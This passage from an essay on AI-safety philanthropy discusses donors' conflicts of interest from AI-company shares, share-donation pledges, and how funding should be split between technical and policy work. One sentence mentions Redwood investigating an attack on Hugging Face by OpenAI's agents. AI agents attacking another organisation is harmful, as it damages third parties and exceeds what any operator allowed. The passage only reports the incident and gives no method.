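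Other donors with AI shares would face a milder version of this problem. If an Anthropic employee funds a group that lobbies for strict rules, opponents can claim that the rules are meant to hurt Anthropic's competitors. Coefficient tried to head off such claims in October by announcing that it and Good Ventures will, by default, give the shares from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any profit. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A policy group that did the same would be safer from this attack but would lose access to much of the new wealth.

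The money may also run short when policy groups need it most. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Redwood, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If findings like Redwood's led to strict laws that lowered share prices, donors who still held shares would have less to give to the next investigation. They could avoid this by selling early and putting the money into a fund.

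If most new wealth went to laboratories, policy work would be no less underfunded. The earlier formula assumed $350 million for technical work and $100 million for policy. At those levels, a funder should move money to policy if doubling the policy money would do at least 29% as much good as doubling the technical money. If technical funding rises to $1 billion and policy funding stays the same, that threshold falls to 10%.
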